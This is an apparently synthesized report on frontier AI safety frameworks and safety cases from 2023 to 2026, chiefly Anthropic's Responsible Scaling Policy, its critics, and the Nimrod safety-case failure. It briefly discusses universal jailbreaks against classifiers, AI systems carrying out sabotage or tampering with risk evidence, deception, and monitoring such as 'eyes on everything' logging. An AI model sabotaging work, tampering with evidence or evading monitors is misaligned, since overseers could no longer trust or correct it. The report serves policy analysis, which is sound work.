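# Frontier AI safety frameworks as a first step towards safety cases, 2023 to 2026

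## What was promised in 2023 and what a safety case is

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which abilities in its models would be dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the same month, ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, set out the general pattern for these policies. OpenAI followed in December with a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework.

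Safety cases are much older than the AI frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence write them before they build or operate something that could kill people. When the AI frameworks appeared, people who knew that tradition of assurance (the engineering work of justifying confidence in a system's safety) objected that the developers had bypassed it. Defenders replied that the frameworks were early steps and that regulation or stronger practice would follow. Whether that reply has held up depends on what each defender said, because a company's commitment can be broken in a way that a person's hope cannot.

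### How an if-then commitment works

The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a given safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a given capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes one such commitment. The company identifies "Red Line Capabilities", abilities that would make a model too risky to store or deploy under its existing safeguards, the ASL-2 Standard, and designs tests for them. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a tier of safeguards matched to a capability threshold. If a model shows one of these abilities, or testers cannot rule one out, Anthropic must apply the stronger ASL-3 Standard, and it commits to pause training or deployment if it cannot yet do so.

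Developers have good reason to decide in advance how they will respond if a finished model fails a test, because by then they have spent heavily on it and want to sell it. Anthropic wrote that naming the alarming test results in advance helps to keep production pressure from loosening standards, though the thresholds may turn out to be crude or arbitrary. It also admitted that it is hard to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers have to push a model to show what it can do, since a well-resourced attacker would, and Anthropic saw no clear line between trying extremely hard to draw out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

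Outsiders can learn a good deal about what the company will do from a commitment of this kind, but it contains no argument that the ASL-3 safeguards are strong enough for a model with red-line abilities, or that a model just short of the line is safe. Anthropic committed to following an assurance process that would validate the ASL-3 Standard, so it promised a later argument for the safeguards, at least.

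### The objection from risk management

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), an October 2023 post by a member of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, criticised that gap. It first describes how other hazardous industries manage risk. An organisation decides how much risk it will accept, stating both likelihood and severity. It searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each possibility is, and changes the project until the estimates fall within the accepted limits. While the project runs, the organisation monitors whether the estimates still hold and reports the results to the people who bear the risk. ISO 31000, the generic international standard for risk management, has much the same outline.

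He then compared ARC Evals' pattern with the standard and found that it lacked a stated level of acceptable risk, a systematic search for threats and an estimate of likelihood. Developers did have tests for dangerous abilities, but he classed these as monitoring, which tracks a risk that somebody has already identified and estimated.

One of ARC's proposed thresholds was a model that could guide most people with any life-sciences degree through developing a biological weapon about as effectively as a specialist with a doctorate could develop one without AI. simeon_c asked why the threshold was most people, and whether a model that did the same for a tenth of them would be acceptable. Nobody can answer that without a stated limit on harm. He made a similar complaint about Anthropic's claim that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world on its own. If "unlikely"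 may mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, no outsider could tell after an accident whether the cause was bad management or bad luck. Nuclear regulators set numerical limits. In the United States, for example, a reactor design must meet a theoretical core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 years.

The missing search for threats worried him for a different reason. He noted that the engineers at Chernobyl did not think their accident was possible, and a developer that tests for a short list of dangers learns nothing about other dangers, including abilities that become harmful only in combination. He also criticized what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a developer continue with a dangerous system because it fears that less careful rivals will build one anyway. Anthropic had a weakened version in its policy, and ARC presented the clause as an option. He argued that every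 developer sees itself as the careful one, so all of them could use the exception.

Anyone can check whether the 2023 documents contain a probability, but other parts of the critique are less certain. He based his suggestion that an ASL-3 system might carry a yearly extinction risk of several percent, and up to 5%, on asking forecasters and AI safety researchers around him. He also granted that risk experts in other industries consider ISO 31000 and its AI-specific offshoot weak. Established practice therefore offered the developers a sequence of steps and some techniques rather than a finished method. One technique was structured expert forecasting, which he thought could supply the numbers, as it had for nuclear plants when accidents were too rare to count. In 2025 SaferAI proposed its own framework, which places most of the risk management before the final training run begins. The group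 said it had not yet made the framework fully adequate because it wanted to keep the text readable for people in AI.

### The replies of 2023 and 2024

The reply simeon_c expected was "That's the V1. We'll raise ambition over time," his own wording for an argument he kept hearing. He asked for evidence that any industry had done so within five years, and noted that aviation took decades and repeated crashes. The defenders who set out their views that autumn were more cautious.

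Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began, had helped to refine the idea and was advocating it. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because developers were unlikely to adopt them universally or to accept adequate oversight, and because the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He predicted that the policies would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they would make it less likely. He estimated that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, which would still leave a lot of risk, and he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". He wanted Anthropic's policy to include audits of its security,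 independent oversight of changes to the policy, and tests with a clearer relationship to risk, the last of which is close to what SaferAI was asking for.

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who disclosed that he had helped draft its policy, made a more political defence. His *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) addressed people who wanted a halt to AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should press companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. He called good policies of this kind a necessary first step and sketched how the rest might go. Companies would commit to stop at certain capability levels, and governments would see the system working and turn it into hard regulation. By the time models might be able to seize control from people, researchers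 would have learned to inspect a model's inner workings well enough to show that it is safe, or development would stay blocked. He described this as one story of success, not necessarily what he expected to happen by default.

Hubinger also replied to the SaferAI post in a comment. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but thought the important question was whether adopting them now would make better rules easier to pass later. He expected further opportunities for legislation as AI's economic importance grew. A commenter on Hubinger's own post feared that policymakers would be left too optimistic, because advocates would defend modest claims when questioned while the public absorbed more ambitious ones. Another wanted a developer to produce a "compelling, externally reviewed argument" before it relaxed any cautious default, which is close to asking for a safety case.

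In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that commercial pressure on developers was growing and that it hoped voluntary commitments would give way first to settled good practice and later to sound regulation. It was looking for lessons in nuclear security, aerospace and other fields, and planned to hire a risk manager to help design its checks.

Of these, only Anthropic made promises, and they concerned its own conduct. It promised to test, to pause if necessary, and to publish the next set of red lines before starting work that needs the ASL-3 Standard. It only hoped for changes across the industry or in law. Christiano made a forecast about probabilities, and Hubinger told a story with a disclaimer. Nobody promised that frameworks would become safety cases, so a failure to get there would not break a promise. It would, however, count against Christiano's forecast if regulation also stalled, and it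 would support the scepticism of simeon_c, whose five-year period ends in October 2028.

### What a safety case contains

The 2023 posts did hint at safety cases. Christiano praised Anthropic's policy for, among other things, its preliminary guidance for ASL-4, the tier above ASL-3. That guidance called for "an affirmative case for safety", which he thought would need new science. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides a safety case into four parts. The claim, called "objectives" in the paper, is that risk stays below some stated level. The argument explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient to show that. The evidence includes test results, analyses and expert judgements. The context, or "scope", sets the conditions under which the argument holds.

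In a safety case for a nuclear reactor, the claim might be that core damage will occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. To argue for it, engineers list the events that could lead to such damage, such as a burst coolant pipe or a loss of outside power. For each event, they show how the plant would cope and how often its protections would fail, and the combined failure rates must be below the limit. Their evidence includes component tests and operating records. The context is the plant's design, site and maintenance rules. If the operator changes the fuel or extends the plant's life, the engineers have to revisit the case.

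According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases were first developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Assurance in those industries had meant following design rules, and a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to ask whether this encouraged companies to think about the safety of their systems as a whole. With a safety case, the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise, and a list of good practices followed is not enough. The developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to build, license or deploy the system. Someone else reviews it, and then it goes to whoever makes the decision, perhaps a board or a regulator. The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin, partly because disasters are rare. Most practitioners consider them effective, but critics have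 long said that they can give a false sense of assurance.

For AI, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the model has a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The case uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it could not do such harm even if it tried. This argument rests on the developer's capability thresholds, which rest in turn on test results, a report by outside testers and a forecast of how much better prompting and tools might make the model. The case lapses when the model has used up a set allowance for such improvements. Once a model has dangerous abilities, its developer would need a safeguards argument, which holds that protections prevent the harm. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case based on their sketch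 would be sound.

The paper also distinguished a framework from a safety case. A framework is one company's policy for all its models, whereas a safety case concerns a single system. A developer could build a case out of its framework by arguing that the model stays below every threshold, but it would also have to justify the framework by explaining why it uses these thresholds and why a model below them is safe enough to release in the chosen way. SaferAI had found this reasoning missing. The paper recommended that developers begin writing and sharing safety cases and commit to using them in deployment decisions. It acknowledged that the methods were at an early stage, that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more capable systems, and that companies and regulators lacked the capacity to review safety cases well.

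Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, went further and proposed making safety cases part of the frameworks. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, pointed out that developers already rely on an unstated inability argument whenever they release a model because it fell short of a threshold. Under his proposal, they would have to state that argument and write a safety case for each new system at set milestones, at least before further development, internal use and release. They would strengthen the framework whenever a case was weak, and hold back further scaling or deployment until a case showed the system to be safe.

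Pistillo reported the objections fairly. Researchers could not yet put a reliable number on their confidence in an AI safety case, so developers had no good way to meet the demand for stated probabilities. One researcher put the chance that companies would manage to produce high-assurance safety cases below 20% and doubted that they would stop scaling without one. Some in the field already called safety cases a failed experiment. At the time of writing, no frontier developer had published a full one. As a fallback, Pistillo proposed phasing in the rule on holding back deployment, or adding safety cases to the frameworks only after developers had published their first. The weakness of the second option is that companies would have to write their first safety cases without a commitment to do so.

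### The Nimrod safety case

If developers do start to produce safety cases, the existence of the document will prove little, as a British military accident showed. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published the Nimrod Review in October 2009.

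The Nimrod had a safety case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extracts from *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew it up with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish", and his explanation that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

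To claim that fuel would not start a fatal fire in that bay, the engineers had to show either that leaking fuel could not reach the hot pipes or that a fire there would go out. The aircraft's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were evidence against the first. The lack of a fire suppressant, which the safety case did not address, was evidence against the second. Anyone looking for reasons the aircraft might be unsafe could have found both.

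Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, later described to a conference of nuclear engineers how the Nimrod safety case was finished. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, with 40% of the listed risks not properly closed off or mitigated, including the fatal one. He called the result "paper safety". He said that military safety cases in general tended to argue that a platform was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe, and that auditors checked the process but not the substance. Years earlier, a transport safety consultant had made much the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails and people seldom asked whether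 the safety case itself was adequate.

More outsiders might not have helped the Nimrod, which already had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, that Haddon-Cave held partly responsible. He also wanted safety cases brought back in-house, because consultants with little knowledge of the aircraft had been writing them. Drawing on Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, he argued that a safety case needs someone able to build it and someone able to attack its assumptions. The second person is too often missing, and making an adviser formally independent does not ensure they have that skill.

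Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would stop assuming safety. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009) records that the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness.

### Five tests

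A reader can use this material to draw up a short list of questions about any document that a developer offers as a safety case or a step towards one.

1. Is there a stated claim? The developer should say what level of risk it considers acceptable, for which system and in which setting, precisely enough that an outsider could tell if the claim turned out false. "Unlikely" with no scale attached falls short.
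2. Is there a structured argument? The text should explain why the evidence supports the claim. A showing that the company followed its own framework is incomplete without reasons for thinking the framework sufficient.
3. Is there evidence, including counter-evidence? A developer that reports only passed tests repeats the Nimrod error. Awkward results, past failures and doubts about the tests belong in the case, along with the reasons for discounting them.
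4. Has there been independent challenge? Someone outside the team that wrote the case must have had the access, the skill and the freedom to attack it. External testing of a model helps, but it differs from external review, in which outsiders judge the written argument.
5. Does a decision depend on the result? If the developer would have trained or released the model whatever the case concluded, the case had no function. Evidence for this test can come from a delay, a changed safeguard, a cancelled release or a rule that the developer demonstrably obeyed.

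The five tests are this report's own. None of the sources above proposes them as a set, and a safety engineer might well add others, such as a requirement to keep the case up to date. They assess the safety case rather than the safety of the model. A harmless system can have a weak case, and the Nimrod flew for decades before the flaw in its design killed anyone.

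## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The policy moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards written arguments for safety, which brought it closer to a safety case. Anthropic also withdrew most of its promises to base training and release decisions on the outcome of its safety assessments. In May 2025, it kept the policy's central commitment by applying the ASL-3 Standard to a new model.

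### The first year and version 2.0

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy settled many details in advance. It required the board to approve the tests beforehand. Testers had to repeat the tests every three months and spend 1% of computing power on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. They also had to establish a sixfold buffer, measured by how much further a model could scale up before its abilities became dangerous.

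The policy's exact rules made compliance easy to check, and in October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under them. Its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortfalls from that review. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an update. Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as asking a model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because the available techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

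Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk to the safety of its models, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. But in three of the four cases it responded by changing the rule. It lengthened the interval from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity over the autonomy tests and dropped the fixed buffer. For the fourth, the missing elicitation methods, it promised closer tracking. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the three-month cycle had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. That is plausible, and a safety engineer might have advised the same change, but would also have noticed that Anthropic could relax a standard it had just missed without a regulator's consent.

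Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic now had to reassess a model after six months' worth of improvements made since training, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

The larger change was to the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, a model passed if it stayed below set scores on tests specified in advance, whereas version 2.0 required staff to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each capability threshold. They would present this case in a Capability Report, and a Safeguards Report would explain why the protections were adequate. Anthropic said that safety case methods had inspired these processes. It added internal critique and advice from outside experts, and kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It also added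 a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, on the grounds that progress might then outrun its ability to evaluate new risks.

Other edits loosened the policy. Previously, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, explaining that the abilities it had first considered would not need ASL-3 protection. The lower ASL-2 security standard no longer included a commitment to defend against distillation, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic also replaced the detailed list of ASL-3 controls with a description of the results they had to achieve.

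### Two changes in the spring of 2025

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, when it was about to fall due. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because capability thresholds do not come grouped in neat levels, so a rule about the next level would add needless complexity. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its web page summary of version 2.1 mentions the new promise but not the old one.

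Anthropic did deliver part of what it had promised. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered a model that can fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one covered a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which AI systems scale up. So by the spring of 2025 Anthropic had described dangers above ASL-3 and some of the safeguards they would require, but it was no longer committed to providing the tests that would show when a model posed those dangers.

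In version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. It also argued that the risk from automated research came from sabotage by the AI system itself, and that theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was mostly irrelevant to it.

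The reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic published it. Its timing was awkward, though, because the company needed to meet the standard eight days later.

### The ASL-3 Standard comes into force

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, applied the ASL-3 Standard to a model. The standard is required for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but Opus 4's knowledge of the subject had improved so much that the company no longer could. It had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but applied the standard as a precaution, as its 2023 commitment intended.

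Anthropic had set out much of what followed in plans it published in October 2024. These described four layers of protection against misuse: access controls fitted to each group of users; classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to spot dangerous prompts and answers in real time; slower monitoring that examines suspicious exchanges in more depth; and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks. By 2026 Anthropic described the protections in force as classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, attacks by its own testers, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and threat intelligence. The company also counted more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

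Anthropic published a report with the release to explain why these measures met its standard. Its safeguards argument assumes that an untrained person would need a long series of correct answers to build a weapon, so the main worry is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably gets past the safeguards on question after question. Classifiers make such a technique hard to find, monitoring and rewards help Anthropic learn of any that people do find, and quick patches limit how long they work. Anthropic did not claim to block every harmful answer, and it did not aim to block commonly available facts or one-off jailbreaks.

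This episode came closer to passing the five tests than anything else Anthropic did under the policy before 2026. The claim covered a named threat and class of attacker, the report gave reasons why the protections should work, and the result changed how the company released a product. However, the claim had no probability attached, and Anthropic itself decided whether its argument was good enough. The episode also did not test the pledge to pause, because the safeguards were ready when the model was.

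### Version 3.0: argument in place of levels

The next threshold, AI R&D-4, proved harder to apply. Under version 2.2, once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage.

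Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, for reasons that remain in the current text. AI's risk to society depends on what several developers do, but the earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world might then end up less safe. Anthropic granted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

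Anthropic's policy now sets out two sets of measures for each capability threshold: those Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the second set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
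| Ability to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the likeliest threats early | The same kind of argument, made to hold against well-funded teams |
| Systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the overall risk in regular risk reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
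| Automated research in fields such as AI itself | Ambitious security research, logging and analysis of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models' own goals |

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry varies by threat. For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, but does not guarantee it. For new kinds of weapon, the gap is wide. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security at about level 4 on a scale devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, but its own plan stays at ASL-3 strength.

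The phrase "strong argument" brings the policy closer to a safety case. Anthropic said it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and preferred to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, this supplies a claim and part of its context, and leaves the developer to provide the argument and evidence. Anthropic also described how the argument might have to grow. A case against sabotage could begin with a simple inability argument. As the models improve, the developer would need to show that it divides up access inside the company, reviews code, and monitors what the models do, and to give evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the developer would also have to consider that they may have tampered with the evidence.

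A list of controls is easier to check than an argument, because anyone with access can see whether the controls are in place. The strength of an argument is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic admitted that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It proposed that third parties, ideally regulators, should decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The policy gives no number for acceptable risk, and phrases like "significantly more likely" have the same weakness that simeon_c found in "unlikely" in 2023.

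The commitment to stop remains in an appendix, with conditions that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match their standard and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

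These conditions do not cover the case that originally worried Anthropic, a close race against rivals with weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Pistillo had wanted developers to hold back any system until a safety case showed it to be safe. Anthropic agreed to write safety arguments, but committed to holding systems back only when its competitors are either far behind or equally careful.

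The policy also brings back what Simeon_c called the "white knight clause", now with a procedure. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds a smaller share of that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. The decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the board and has no financial stake in the company. Readers can therefore see when Anthropic relies on this reasoning, but Anthropic still judges for itself whether it is one of the careful developers.

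### Roadmap goals and later revisions

Anthropic replaced some of its old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself against. It also promised to avoid lowering a goal simply because it could not reach it. Its early record is reasonably good. By April 2026, the company had launched the ambitious security projects on its list, replaced that goal with more detailed ones, and finished an internal report on data retention.

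A third goal was to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks as well as the hundreds of people in Anthropic's reward programme combined, at least for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed moderate confidence in meeting it. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September. The deadline and the standard for comparison make this goal easier to check than any of the industry recommendations, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

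Four revisions of the policy followed version 3.0 within five months. In version 3.1 (2 April), Anthropic clarified the threshold for automated research. Readers had been unsure whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to the productivity of researchers or the speed at which AI capabilities improve, and Anthropic confirmed that it meant the speed. It also stated that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new kinds of weapon and the rules for reporting on individual models between risk reports.

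Version 3.4, effective 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose whenever it has cut material from the public version of a risk report. But only a group of at least 200 employees must now receive the fully unredacted text, where previously all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The narrower access matters because the policy relies on employees to object if Anthropic removes too much from the public version.

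### The argument over the rewrite

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3.0 among actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's reputation for caution. He said it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. He also objected to the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements, which he said has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, reproduces the list and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

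Amodei answered with his own list, which included the company's support for SB 53 (California's law on frontier AI), its unusually aggressive filtering of biological questions, its delay of a model called Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its detailed public reports. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a good deal by making these choices, though he thought circumstances had forced several of them. He concluded that the company is good compared with the alternatives but may still fall short of what the situation requires.

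Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how one reads its commitments. It always called the policy a living document, and by its own determinations it never had a model past a threshold without the matching safeguards. So it cancelled its pledge to pause before it had to act on it, as it had earlier done with its commitment to define ASL-4. But a pledge cannot protect a company's standards from production pressure if the company can cancel it when that pressure grows.

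The strength of the collective-action argument depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. If they would continue at the same speed, a pause by one company would gain little time, and the field would lose some safety research. If Anthropic's own progress is part of what drives them, a pause might slow everyone. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract talent and push others to copy them. He acknowledged that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

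The rewrite also removed the companies' commitment to stop, which was the first step in the route to binding law that Hubinger described in 2023. Anthropic still wants the law, but it now asks governments to impose a condition that it no longer imposes on itself, except under the terms of the appendix. This can be read as realism about competition or as evidence that voluntary commitments weaken when they become expensive. Christiano already thought in 2023 that such commitments could not replace regulation.

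### November 2026: the research threshold

Anthropic declared in a document for investors that the threshold for automated research had been met. The threshold is met if either the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

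Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the rate of progress. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute rises ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. Progress has doubled if the 81-fold rise takes only one year. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026 the company added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

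Unlike most of the 2023 thresholds, this one includes a number, but applying it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that METR's evidence showed Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

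Anthropic's own position changed within 15 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares went on sale. In the original, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

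The policy allows for this, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. Acting on a forecast makes sense if the evidence arrives late, and benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research that produced it. But outsiders can check past results more easily than forecasts, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. He found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, had promised on 5 November to publish within weeks an analysis of where the company stood against the policy.

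Just before the stock-market listing, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, repeats this description but draws only on the newspaper's headline and opening lines, so Anthropic's filing is the better source. In it, Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications".

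Under the policy, meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's plan in the last row of the table. The main new element is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. In October, Anthropic had already reached its goal for finding jailbreaks. It is less clear whether its promise to delay applies, because that promise concerns "highly capable" models, which it defines as those it concludes have crossed the research threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it did not yet have. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Even if a model did qualify, Anthropic would have to delay only if the conditions about its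 competitors were also met.

### The delay and the waiting period

Anthropic listed on 19 November and was valued at $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Amodei said at the opening bell that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and will remain under human control. He did not make this conditional on what competitors do. Taken literally, his statement is a stronger promise than the one in the policy, though he made it in a speech, and Anthropic cannot amend the speech or the expectations it created.

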